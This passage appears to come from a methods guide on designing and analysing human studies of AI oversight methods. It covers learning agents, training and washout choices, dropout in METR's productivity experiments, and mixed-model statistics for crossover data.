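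In the easy-to-hard group, 54% of people said they had adopted a similar progression in their own teaching. Robots trained on this group's later demonstrations had a median success rate of 90% on the original task and 45% on the new one. For robots trained by the EARLY group, both medians were zero.

Those success rates probably exaggerate the difference in teaching. The researchers appear to have trained each group's robots with the same algorithm that had guided the group, so good demonstrations could have failed because of a poor algorithm. They could have separated the effect of the teaching from that of the algorithm by running both algorithms on both groups' demonstrations. Still, if people keep a strategy they learned from one agent's requests, restarting the agent won't restore their original way of teaching.

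### What teachers believe about the learner

People can respond only to what they see and believe about the agent, which may differ from what it is doing. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues asked whether it matters if people know they are teaching. They had students give positive and negative feedback to a TAMER agent that was learning Tetris. They told 27 students that the agent would learn from their feedback and 30 that they were critiquing a recording.

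The researchers had expected teachers either to ease off once the agent was good enough or to pay more attention than critics, but they found no significant difference in how often people gave feedback or how well their agents played. They calculated that the data made "no difference" more than four times as likely as the alternative on both measures, which is moderate evidence and applies only to those measures. The supposed critics were in fact watching an agent that responded to them, so the experiment doesn't show that people would treat a real recording the same way.

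Seeing the agent's progress may matter more than a label. In *Batch versus Interactive Learning by Demonstration*, Zang, Tian and colleagues had 20 people teach an agent a small version of Pac-Man. Ten demonstrated 30 games without seeing what the agent had learned. The other ten demonstrated 15, then watched the agent play and could step in with up to 15 corrections. By the end, the second group's agents scored higher (p = 0.023), although their teachers had given only 24 demonstrations on average.

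Seven of the ten people who watched the agent said they had changed their strategy. The game logs support this, showing that they chose different moves before and after watching, even in the same situations. Those whose agents did badly at first changed the most, and early performance accounted for 83% of the variation in how much people changed.

Zang and colleagues take this to mean that teachers adapt to the learner. But poor players would probably train poor agents at first and also have the most to gain from practice, which would produce the same pattern. Comparing the early and late demonstrations of the group that never saw the agent would have helped separate these explanations. Randomly assigning good and bad agents after the 15th game would have been even better.

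The agent's progress also affected how long people wanted to continue. Five of those who watched its progress said they would go on until the agent performed well or stopped improving, while everyone in the other group gave a length of time or a number of games. If overseers can stop when they like, as in Srivastava and colleagues' Minecraft study, those whose agents learn slowly may give more feedback.

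Teachers also tend to assume that their feedback helps. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people worked with an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid. Most could accept or reject each update after watching the old and new versions side by side. When the new version was worse overall, people who watched both versions on the board they had just corrected chose correctly only 42% of the time, compared with 73% for people who watched a board where the two versions differed most. Some of these updates may have helped on the corrected board and done harm elsewhere, so people may have judged what they saw quite well. Even so, researchers shouldn't measure an agent's improvement by overseers' impressions of it.

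### Ways to control the agent

Researchers can hold parts of the loop still, but each remedy has a cost.

| Remedy | What it achieves | What it gives up or leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the agent each period | No learning passes from one agent to the next | The overseer keeps old habits and standards |
| Freeze the agent | Everyone sees the same behaviour | Feedback has no effect |
| Replay an agent's learning | Everyone sees the same improvement | Overseers have no influence over it |
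| Match ("yoke") two overseers to one agent | Both see the same agent at the same time | Only one of them influences it |
| Test all agents at fixed times | Every agent faces the same test | The cause of any difference stays unclear |
| Swap overseers and agents at the end | Separates good overseers from agents that are easy to judge | Extra time, and no information about earlier stages |
| Simulate the overseers | Cheap, repeatable runs | The reactions of real people |

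### What a frozen agent can measure

Researchers can use a frozen agent to compare how well people judge the same behaviour under each method. If the agent learns, they are instead comparing whole systems of person, method and agent, and this comparison can favour a different method.

Suppose overseers watch a frozen agent and catch 80% of its mistakes with method A and 70% with method B. When the agents can learn, the one overseen with method A quickly stops making obvious mistakes. After an hour, it makes mistakes on 10% of tasks. Most of these mistakes are subtle, and overseers catch only half of them. The agent overseen with method B still makes mistakes on 30% of tasks, and overseers catch 70% of them. Method A now has the lower catch rate, but overseers miss mistakes on 5% of tasks with A and 9% with B.

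A company that wants people to check a finished product should look at the result with the frozen agent, while one that wants to train an agent needs the result with learning agents. A single frozen agent may be unusually easy to judge with one method, so a study should include several frozen agents from different stages of training.

Overseers may not realise that an agent is frozen. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of the studies, scripted movements, gaze or other responses made robots appear to be learning when they were not. People changed their demonstrations, exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing, to no effect. Researchers who use a frozen agent should tell people that it won't learn, or they may measure people's frustration at failing to teach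 it. The alright dog, which repeated its detour for a third time, may have caused this kind of frustration.

### Replays, matched agents and a fixed set of agents

In a replay, researchers record one agent as it learns and show the same recording to people using different oversight methods. Unlike a frozen agent, the recorded agent improves over time, and because everyone sees the same recording, any difference in their judgements can't come from the agent. But researchers can't tell from a replay whether one method would have taught the agent faster.

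With matched agents, one person's feedback trains an agent while a partner judges the same behaviour with another method. Knox and colleagues used a partial version of this design in a second Tetris experiment, which tested whether people would give more feedback to an agent that played worse whenever they stopped responding. In one group, the agent reacted this way to its own trainer. In another, the agent learned from its own trainer, but a partner's feedback determined how often it was made to play worse, so the trainer saw these lapses but could not influence them. In a third group, the agents were never made to play worse.

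The groups did not differ reliably in how often they gave feedback, and the agents that never misbehaved on purpose learned to play better. When the researchers looked only at trainers whose agents had learned to play well, they found weak evidence that misbehaviour in response to the trainer increased feedback (p < 0.1). But choosing people by their results can create differences between groups that started out alike. It also shrank the sample, because excluding one person meant excluding their partner, and only ten people remained in each of the two matched groups.

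Solomon and colleagues used a compromise between a frozen agent and one that learns freely. They trained six policies in advance, and after each round of corrections the system proposed one that agreed well with the participant. The agent changed in response to feedback, but the researchers could measure every possible version beforehand. This suits a study of how people react to change, but it can't show how fast two methods would train an agent from scratch, or whether one of them would teach it something unexpected.

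### Testing and swapping

Even when agents learn freely, researchers can test them all the same way. Knox and colleagues saved a copy of each agent after every 80 moves and had the copy play 20 games without further feedback. They turned off the deliberate misbehaviour for these tests, so agents weren't penalised for having misbehaved during training.

The tests should include situations the overseer has not seen. In Solomon and colleagues' control group, which had to accept every update, 74% of updates improved the agent on the board where the person gave feedback, but only 65% improved its average over a fixed set of 18 boards.

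Giving the agents the same test shows which are better, but not how well their overseers judge. To measure that, the researcher can have the overseers swap agents at the end. Every overseer judges both kinds of agent with the same interface, and half start with each kind. The invented figures below show the share of mistakes that overseers catch.

| | Agents trained with A | Agents trained with B |
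|---|---|---|
| Overseers who practised with A | 60% | 75% |
| Overseers who practised with B | 55% | 70% |

People who practised with A catch 5 percentage points more of the mistakes than people who practised with B, whichever agents they oversee. Both groups catch 15 points more when overseeing B's agents, perhaps because those agents are worse. Without the swap, the researcher would see only each group with its own agents, 60% for A and 70% for B, and might wrongly conclude that B produces better overseers.

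### Simulated overseers

A simulated overseer is a program that generates feedback, usually from the task's true score. Researchers can run it thousands of times and change one habit at a time, but the result depends on the habits they give it. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that MacGlashan and colleagues tested algorithms with artificial feedback and found that whether an algorithm settled on a good policy depended critically on whether the feedback matched its assumptions. A simulated overseer whose praise fades would therefore tend to favour COACH, and one that always gives an action the same mark would suit TAMER.

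Ramesh and colleagues also used simulated trainers to estimate how much contrast effects could harm learning. They multiplied the game's own rewards by a number that started at 1 and fell as the agent's record score rose, to mimic a trainer who becomes harder to please. They varied how steeply the number fell and how often it changed. The table gives the agents' average scores at the end of training.

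| Game | Normal rewards | Linear fall, one change halfway | Exponential fall, change at every record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.4 | 16.0 | −6.8 |
| Breakout | 24.2 | 40.9 | 0.3 |
| Space Invaders | 83.1 | 99.8 | 43.8 |
| Beam Rider | 489.4 | 988.5 | 239.7 |

The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 98%, matches the result for Breakout with an exponential fall. No human trained these agents, and the researchers did not set the size of the fall from the ratings their 900 participants gave, so the 98% isn't an estimate of the loss that real contrast effects cause. The mildest version raised the score in all four games. The simulations do show that some learning algorithms are very sensitive to a trainer whose standards keep rising, which is a good reason to measure how quickly real trainers' standards rise.

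Recorded demonstrations can also stand in for live participants. For their simulation experiments, Hou and Eiben collected 60 successful demonstrations per task from one expert and supplied the closest match whenever the robot made a request. This is a reasonable way to test an algorithm, but the recordings can't include any reaction to the robot. They also leave out failures, which were common among the live participants. While giving ten successful demonstrations, they failed a median of 5 times with the easy-to-hard algorithm and 11 times with EARLY.

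### One overseer and one agent make one observation

A learning agent can produce a lot of data, but all of it depends on the same person and the same early luck. If an agent never learned to play, twenty of its games all measure the same failure. In the second Tetris experiment, 47 of the 79 agents cleared more than 100 lines per game by the ninth test, 23 cleared one line or none, and hardly any fell in between.

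Suppose 20 overseers each train an agent with the same method, and the researcher tests each agent on 20 tasks. The agents succeed on half the tasks on average, but their true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error of the method's average is then about 5.0 points, but treating the 400 task results as independent would give 2.5. Testing each agent on 200 tasks instead of 20 reduces the standard error only to 4.5, while doubling the number of overseers, each with their own agent, reduces it to 3.6.

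The mistake matters most when researchers compare methods. If two methods were equally good and each had 20 such agents, researchers who counted every task separately would find a statistically significant difference about a third of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

In a crossover, where each overseer trains one agent with each method, the difference between those two agents is one observation. When two people share a matched agent, the pair is one observation. Researchers can retrain an agent several times on the same recorded feedback to see how much of its score was luck in training. The retrained agents don't count as new observations, because they all learn from one person's feedback on the original agent's behaviour.

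## Running the sessions: training, breaks, fresh items and dropout

Random assignment gives every method a fair start, but the comparison can become unfair once the sessions begin. One method may need more training than the schedule allows, or may be so tiresome that people leave. Decisions about training, breaks and pay therefore help determine which difference between the methods a study measures.

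### How much training to give

Researchers can give everyone the same amount of instruction or train each person to a criterion, having them practise until they reach a set standard. If the amount is the same for everyone, it can be measured in minutes or in practice judgements, and these two measures can give opposite results.

In the two invented learning curves from earlier, accuracy with method A is 70% from the start, while accuracy with method B starts at 60% and climbs towards 80%. A judgement takes 20 seconds with A and 60 seconds with B.

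| Training | Practice judgements, A | Practice judgements, B | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes each | 30 | 10 | 70% | 67.9% |
| 30 judgements each | 30 | 30 | 70% | 75.5% |
| Until within 2 points of the method's ceiling | 0 | 46 | 70% | 78% |

After ten minutes, A is ahead only because people using B have practised a third as often. Comparing them then is unfair to B if the goal is to compare the methods when overseers are practised, but it's the right comparison for a company that will give new reviewers ten minutes of training and then only a few questions each.

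Training to a criterion suits studies of practised use, provided the criterion isn't the outcome being measured. If everyone had to reach 75% accuracy before the main test and method A couldn't get people to that level, its users would qualify only by luck. If both methods could get people to 75%, everyone would start the test at about the same level, and the difference between the methods would show up mainly in training time.

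A better criterion is whether people can operate the method. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used a criterion of this kind in an experiment on professional programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes live training in Cursor, an AI code editor. The researchers checked that developers could get Cursor to edit files, accept its changes and return to an earlier version. In a debate study, the equivalent might be checking that people can find the passage a debater has quoted and state what each side is arguing for.

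Short qualifying tests let lucky people through. If passing takes at least eight right answers out of ten, someone with a true accuracy of 70% passes 38% of the time, and someone guessing between two options passes 5% of the time. With five attempts, each on new questions, those chances rise to 91% and 25%. The qualifying questions shouldn't count towards the results, because passing scores tend to overstate people's accuracy. Researchers also need a limit on training time, after which everyone moves on to the main test whether or not they have passed. If people who fail are excluded instead, the harder method may lose more of them, and those who remain will be unusually able.

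People also arrive with different experience. Of METR's developers, 93% had used tools like ChatGPT but only 44% had used Cursor. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run "human uplift" studies, which measure how access to AI changes people's performance. One interviewee expected complete novices to gain little at first and perhaps much more after six months of learning. The interviewees suggested introductory training and randomising separately within groups of similar experience. Separate randomisation is worth doing even with good training, because an hour's lesson won't make a novice as skilled as someone who has used the tool for a year.

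### Practice items and feedback

Practice items affect how much people trust a method. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. They first saw five example cases in which the AI software had correctly marked an aneurysm. The researchers chose these examples partly to build trust in the software.

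The software then raised at least one false alarm in half of the test cases. Without its marks, the three least experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 judgements that the falsely marked places contained no aneurysm. With the marks, they were certain in only 7 of 30. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 either way.

The one-sided examples may have made the novices more trusting. Kim and colleagues estimate that only about one in nine of the software's marks would indicate a real aneurysm in ordinary use, so daily users would see many false alarms. Their result therefore applies better to first use than to daily use. For a study of daily use, practice items should include the method's typical mistakes about as often as people will meet them at work.

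Giving people the correct answer after each question teaches them both the task and how far to trust the method. This suits a study of overseers who will later find out whether they were right, for example when software they approved works or crashes. Many overseers never find out, and a study with constant feedback would probably overstate how well they will do. To study practised overseers, a reasonable compromise is to give feedback during training and withhold it during the test. Feedback should be the same for every method, or its benefits will be mistaken for those of the method that had more of it.

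### Session length, breaks and pay

A short session mainly measures how the oversight methods differ at first use, before people tire. If staff will review an AI system's work all day, the study needs some measurements from late in the day.

Breaks after a fixed number of questions can put a slow method at a disadvantage. With a break every 25 questions, people using A in the example above would work for about 8 minutes at a time, and people using B for 25 minutes. Breaks after a fixed working time are better for comparing accuracy after equal working time. If staff will choose their own breaks in the real job, participants should too, and the researcher should record when they stop. A crossover also needs a break between periods so that people don't start the second method tired from the first.

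Paying per question has a similar problem. At 20 cents a question, people using A would earn $36 an hour and people using B would earn $12, which gives the second group a reason to rush or leave. Hourly pay removes that difference but rewards working slowly. A bonus for correct answers discourages rushing, though it may also make people more careful than they would be at work.

The researcher also has to decide when participants stop. A fixed number of questions suits a target defined by practice, such as accuracy over the first 50 judgements, but people using the slower method will have worked longer by the end. A fixed time suits a target defined by working time, such as the quality of an hour's work. However, people will then have had different amounts of practice, and slow workers may never reach the later questions.

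### What a washout can do

A washout period can relieve fatigue and let people forget particular items, but it may not remove a skill. People who had guidance while learning to teach robots still taught them better after the guidance ended.

Radiologists use washouts mainly because they often show readers the same image twice. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, researchers often leave at least a month between readings of a case. But *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* covers 12 crossover studies of AI aids, with gaps ranging from a few hours to two months. That review cites a recommendation of at least two weeks, but warns that people may remember difficult cases for much longer. It also warns that doctors' diagnostic standards may change during a long gap.

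Kim and colleagues divided the scans at random into two sets. In each session, readers used the software on one set and worked unaided on the other. They swapped the sets after a washout of at least four weeks, which averaged 45 days.

The swap accounts for practice effects, which the washout can't do. Each session included both aided and unaided readings, so any speed-up between sessions cancels out if the sets are of equal size. The false-alarm cases were slightly unbalanced, with four in one set and six in the other. If all the readers first used the software on the same set, a fifth of any change between sessions would remain in the false-alarm result. Having half the readers first use the software on one set and half on the other would remove it.

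*Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues, 2026) had less protection against memory and practice. Six radiologists each read 375 chest X-rays four times, or 1,500 readings per person. In the first session, they read the images unaided and then again with AI software. A month later, they did the same with the software on a different setting. The researchers randomised the order of the settings but not of the cases, and did not adjust for repeated exposure.

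Tomiyama and colleagues found that reading times were 41% shorter with one setting and 46% shorter with the other. Kim and colleagues, who kept aided and unaided readings of the same scan weeks apart, found that reading times fell by 24%. The tasks differ, but Tomiyama and colleagues attribute their time saving largely to readers seeing the same image a second time. They call their comparison of aided and unaided reading exploratory, and say that learning, recall and fatigue may have affected it.

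They have more confidence in the comparison between the two settings, because a month separated them. One setting was meant to miss fewer abnormalities and the other to raise fewer false alarms. The table shows specificity for nodules and other opacities in the lungs. Specificity is the share of images without an abnormality that readers correctly judged to be clear.

| Software setting in that session | Unaided reading | Reading with the software |
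|---|---|---|
| Fewer missed abnormalities | 54.8% | 52.3% |
| Fewer false alarms | 59.1% | 57.3% |

With the software, specificity was 5 points higher on the second setting than on the first, which the paper presents as its main result. But most of that advantage, more than 4 points, already existed when the same readers worked unaided, before they saw that session's marks. The software lowered specificity on both settings, by amounts that differed by less than a point. The unaided gap may be due to chance, or to habits the readers had picked up from the other setting a month earlier.

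A long washout does not remove the need to vary the order of conditions. In *Bringing light to the reading room*, four neuroradiologists looked for bleeding in scans in a brightly lit room, then read the same scans in a standard dim room more than six months later. They may well have forgotten the images, but they all used the bright room first, so anything they learned in the meantime would make the dim room look better.

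### Balancing memory or using fresh items

Some researchers balance the effects of memory instead of waiting for it to fade. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists write reports on 50 X-rays, once with AI suggestions and once without. The study had no formal washout period, but it spread the work over several days and made either version equally likely to come first. Writing time was 7.8% lower on average with the suggestions (p = 0.08), and the change for individual radiologists ranged from a 27% decrease to a 9% increase.

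This balance works only if people remember equally well after each method. If reading a debate makes a question more memorable than working alone does, memory becomes another source of unequal carryover. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* notes a lack of research on how much memory bias counterbalancing removes, so researchers shouldn't assume it removes all of the bias.

Fresh items avoid the problem because nobody judges the same question twice. Radiologists have good reason to reuse cases, since suitable scans with a reliable diagnosis can be scarce and reusing them removes differences in difficulty. Researchers who study debate or critiques can often find more questions, so they should normally use new ones in each period and rotate the question sets between methods.

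Long gaps are also risky when the study involves a live AI system. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had noticed a model refusing more requests after an update, and warned that a three-month study could end up comparing different systems. If overseers only read what the AI produces, experimenters can avoid this by generating all the material in advance.

### Repeating one task with three kinds of guidance

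Fresh items matter even more when remembering the item means knowing how to do the task. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, 12 people each did four practical tasks (making tea, pinwheel sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and applying a tourniquet) three times: once unaided, once with paper instructions and once with an AI agent that guided them through a headset. The researchers used all six possible orders of these conditions. The table gives the share of successful attempts, grouped by the guidance people had the first time.

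| Guidance in use | First attempt | Later, after starting with AI | Later, after starting with paper | Later, after starting unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 20% | 67% | 50% | – |
| Paper | 29% | 75% | – | 60% |
| AI | 70% | – | 80% | 100% |

On first attempts, AI guidance beat no guidance by 50 points. People who started unaided did even better with the AI later, which gives a difference of 80 points. People who started with the AI remained almost as good without it, which gives a difference of 3. A crossover that averaged these two orders would report about 42 points. (This assumes that the first-attempt rates were the same in every order.)

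The paper concludes that AI guidance teaches people more than practice alone. The unaided results fit this, with 67% success after starting with the AI and 50% after starting with paper, but the evidence is limited. Twelve people and four tasks gave only 48 first attempts, or 16 for each kind of guidance if divided evenly. None of the three first-attempt percentages matches a whole number of successes out of 16, so either the groups were uneven or some attempts are missing. The later columns also appear to combine second and third attempts, which would mean some people had already used both other kinds of guidance.

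A washout period would do little here unless people forgot how to make the sandwiches. A new recipe each time would be better, although people would still get used to the headset. First attempts took 187 seconds on average with the AI and 106 seconds unaided, so stopping attempts at two minutes could have made the AI look much worse.

### When people refuse to work without the tool

People can get so used to a method that they will no longer take part in the comparison. METR's experiment on programmers shows that this can happen within a year.

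In the first round, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from their own open-source projects. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly allowed or banned AI for that task. The developers received $150 an hour and usually recorded their screens. Across 246 tasks, allowing AI made the work take 19% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

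A second round began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first round, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they consider its results unreliable. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of the participants surveyed, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if the researchers had banned AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks.

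Pay had meanwhile fallen to $50 an hour. METR thinks the cut probably contributed, but that the main cause was the developers' higher expectations of AI. Both changed between the rounds, so the experiment can't show how much each mattered.

### Which way the bias runs

Withholding tasks probably makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The average saving across all 100 is 26%. If the developer withholds 20 of the tasks with the larger saving, the average for the 80 submitted is 20%. The comparison is still fair for the submitted tasks, because the researchers assign AI after the developer has chosen them, but it doesn't measure the saving across all the developer's tasks.

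Unfinished tasks are more damaging because they go missing after random assignment. Suppose a developer is assigned ten tasks without AI. Eight would take 60 minutes each and two would take 240, an average of 96. With AI, eight similar tasks take 50 minutes each and two take 100, an average of 60, so AI really saves 37.5%. If the developer abandons the two slow tasks when AI is banned, the average without AI falls to 60 minutes and the measured saving disappears. Replacing the missing times with the average of the finished tasks wouldn't help, since the abandoned ones were the slowest.

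METR estimated that AI reduced completion time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). It considers these figures likely lower bounds on the true saving. That is plausible, but developers in the first round expected AI to save them time when it didn't, so it may also have saved less time on the withheld tasks than developers expected.

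The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for evidence of the bias in the tasks that developers did submit. AI saved about 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This supports METR's view of the bias, though TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a larger difference, and did not report the uncertainty. TFD's rough adjustment for missing tasks and developers raised the overall saving from 6% to 20%. On TFD's figures, adjusting for the missing tasks alone would raise it only to about 10%. Most of the remaining increase comes from assuming that the missing developers resemble the one with the largest estimated saving, so the 20% is closer to a generous scenario than an estimate.

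Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran. AI would look slower than it was if they counted the waiting time, and faster if they left out time spent checking on the agent. Some also said that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, which a comparison of times can't measure.

### What METR could do instead

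Of the six alternatives METR proposes, shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay stay closest to the original question, because people may accept a few days without AI for enough money. But developers who have worked with AI for a year may be out of practice at working without it. The experiment would then measure how much they would lose by giving up AI now, rather than how much they gained by adopting it.

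Another option is to assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none. This reduces the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but METR expects it to deter more developers and to have less statistical power.

Giving everyone the same task prevents participants from choosing easy or convenient ones. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active time to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to work without AI, so people had less reason to refuse. However, the pilot measures only the benefit of a newer model over an older one, on a single task.

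The remaining proposals don't require anyone to give up AI, but they provide weaker evidence about its effect on people. In observational data, developers choose when to use AI, so the tasks with and without it differ. METR examined 5,305 transcripts of its own staff working with a coding agent, but only to find an upper limit on the productivity gain. Questionnaires are cheap, but METR (2026) warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately, and developers in the first round got even the direction of the effect wrong. Testing AI agents without people measures what the agents can do, which is only part of what a person gains from using them.

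For oversight research, the fixed task is the most useful of these. Researchers usually choose the questions anyway, and they can compare two assisted methods, such as debate and AI-written critiques, without asking anyone to work unaided. If they need an unaided baseline, they can add a well-paid group that works without assistance.

### Recording who leaves and what goes missing

Dropout can make two equally good methods appear to differ. Suppose each method has 100 overseers, half of whom are right 80% of the time and half 60%. If 25 of the weaker overseers drop out of one method and nobody leaves the other, the average accuracies are 73.3% and 70%. The gap can be larger even when both methods lose the same number of people. If one loses 25 weaker overseers and the other loses 25 stronger ones, the averages are 73.3% and 66.7%.

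A study may also have to exclude people who finish, because their data are incomplete. In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, 76 of 82 registered readers completed both sessions, but only 33 had the complete data that the main analysis required.

To make such losses visible, the researcher should keep a record for every person and every item from before random assignment. It should include:

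- people who declined after reading what the study involved, and their reasons
- items that participants could have submitted but withheld, with forecasts of how long each would take under each method
- each person's experience and their score on a short test before assignment
- the assigned method and order, and when the participant learned of them
- every item that someone started, skipped or abandoned, with the time spent on it
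- breaks, missed sessions and the point at which anyone left
- pay, bonuses and any changes to them
- the version of the AI system in use on each day
- any use of a forbidden tool

The test before assignment is especially useful because it shows whether the people who left one method were weaker or stronger than those who left the other. Forecasts made before assignment allow the same comparison between abandoned tasks.

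People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested monitoring the control group for use of forbidden tools and offering an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. They proposed removing those participants' data. But people who secretly used AI may have been the ones who found the work hardest, in which case removing them would make the control group look better than it was. It is safer to keep everyone in the main comparison and report separately how the result changes without the rule-breakers.

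## Analysing the results

The average score under each method doesn't show whether accuracy changed with practice, or how much the result depends on a few unusual overseers or questions. A regression model can estimate both together, but it can't recover information the design never collected. For example, a crossover with only two methods and two orders can't show whether the gap between methods changed because of practice or because the first method affected how overseers used the second.

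### A model for right and wrong answers

When each judgement is either right or wrong, analysts usually model the log-odds of a right answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of being right. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to log-odds of 0.41, and 68% to 0.75. For a crossover of methods A and B, the model is

log-odds = β₀ + β₁ × method + β₂ × period + β₃ × sequence + β₄ × trial + β₅ × method × trial + *u* + *v* × method + *w*

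Method is 1 for A and 0 for B. Period is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Sequence is 1 for overseers who start with A and 0 for the others. Trial is the number of judgements the overseer has already made in that period, so it starts at 0.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | Log-odds for a typical overseer's first judgement, using B, in the group that starts with B |
| β₁ | Advantage of A at the first judgement of a period |
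| β₂ | Change from the first period to the second, whichever method is in use |
| β₃ | Difference between the group that starts with A and the group that starts with B |
| β₄ | Change with each further judgement under B |
| β₅ | How much more accuracy changes with each judgement under A than under B |
| *u* | How much better this overseer is than a typical one |
| *v* | How much more this overseer gains from A than a typical one |
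| *w* | How much easier this question is than a typical one |

The last three terms are random effects, which means the analyst treats the overseers and questions as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. A model that combines random effects with ordinary coefficients is called a mixed model. A parallel-group study omits the period and sequence terms and *v*, because nobody uses both methods.

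Because the model also contains method × trial, β₁ is the advantage of A when trial equals 0, not the average advantage. If the analyst sets trial 0 at the middle of the period, β₁ is the advantage there. The model fits equally well either way, so a paper that reports β₁ should say which point is trial 0.

Effects in log-odds also need to be converted to percentage points. A coefficient of 0.35 for A corresponds to a rise in accuracy from 60% to 68%, but from 90% to only 92.7%. If overseers improve with practice, A's advantage can therefore shrink in percentage points while staying constant in log-odds. An analyst who finds that the advantage changes with practice should check whether it changes on both scales.

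A typical overseer's accuracy also differs from the average accuracy. If a typical overseer's log-odds of being right are 1, and log-odds vary between overseers with a standard deviation of 1, the typical overseer is right 73% of the time, but the average across overseers is about 70%. To report an advantage in percentage points, the analyst can use the model to predict every overseer's accuracy on every question under A and under B, average each set of predictions and take the difference between the two averages.

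Cruz and colleagues prefer generalised estimating equations for crossover data, which model the average across people directly and don't require an assumption about how their abilities are distributed. But the usual form of this method accounts for similarity only among answers from the same person, and not among answers to the same question. Its standard errors can also be too small when there are few people. A mixed model suits most oversight studies better, because a few dozen overseers usually share one set of questions.

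### From a straight line to a practice curve

The trial term assumes that log-odds change by the same amount with every judgement. Real improvement usually slows down, and a straight line can then mislead. In the earlier invented example, accuracy under B rises from 60% towards 80%, while accuracy under A stays at 70%. The table shows the straight line that best fits B's accuracy over the first 60 judgements. (It uses percentages instead of log-odds to keep the arithmetic simple.)

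| Judgements made | True accuracy, B | Straight line, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 65.3% |
| 30 | 75.5% | 73.7% |
| 60 | 79.0% | 82.0% |
| 120 | 80.0% | 98.6% |

The line gives the correct average over the 60 judgements, 73.7%. But it underestimates B's disadvantage at first use, giving 5 points instead of 10, and its prediction for 120 judgements is absurd. A straight line is therefore good enough for a study that only needs the session average, but not for one about first use or long practice.

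To fit a practice curve instead, the analyst replaces trial in both places with

*P* = e^(−*n*/*s*)

where *n* is the number of judgements already made and *s* sets the speed of learning. *P* is 1 at the first judgement and approaches 0 with practice, which makes the coefficients easy to use:

- The early difference between A and B is β₁ + β₅.
- The late difference, after endless practice, is β₁.
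- The average difference comes from predicting accuracy at each judgement under both methods, then averaging.

In the example, β₁ is −0.54 and β₅ is 0.98, so A is ahead of B by 0.44 in log-odds at first use (70% against 60%) and behind by 0.54 in the long run (70% against 80%). Over the first 60 judgements, B is ahead by about 4 percentage points on average.

The software can estimate *s*, but the estimate may be very uncertain with noisy yes-or-no data. The analyst can instead take a value from a pilot and check whether the early and late differences change much when other values are used. If one method takes much longer to learn than the other, each needs its own *s*. If learning follows a power curve, a power of the trial number can replace the exponential.

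The late difference is also a prediction, and it may assume more practice than anyone in the study had. If *s* is 20 and overseers stop after 20 judgements, 37% of the learning is still to come. It is safer to report the difference at the last judgement that most overseers reached. Cruz and colleagues use splines, flexible curves made of joined pieces, to follow changes over time without choosing a formula in advance. Splines are useful for checking the shape of a practice curve, but they are unreliable beyond the end of the data.

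### Why 4,000 judgements are not 4,000 observations

Suppose that 40 overseers each answer 50 questions with oversight method A and 50 with method B, and get about 70% of them right. If all 4,000 judgements were independent, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between the methods would be about 1.4 percentage points.

Now suppose that A's advantage varies between overseers with a standard deviation of 10 points. The true standard error is then about 2.1 points. If the methods were equally good on average, an analyst who assumed independence would find a statistically significant difference about 18% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

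Including only *u* in the model doesn't solve this, because it allows some overseers to be better than others but still assumes that everyone gains the same amount from A. The model also needs *v*. Senn and Hildebrand (1991), in *Crossover trials, degrees of freedom, the carryover problem and its dual*, argued that statisticians had paid great attention to carryover but little to the parallel problem of treatments working differently for different people. A simple remedy is to calculate one difference per overseer and analyse those 40 numbers.

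A method's advantage can also vary between questions. Debate might help a lot with a question about a long story but not at all with one about arithmetic. Suppose the study uses 100 questions, rotated between the methods, and A's advantage varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error rises to 2.6 points, and the false-positive rate for an analyst who assumes independence rises above 25%. Recruiting more overseers could not bring the standard error below 1.5 points, because they would all answer the same 100 questions. The analyst can account for this variation by adding another random effect that lets A's advantage vary by question.

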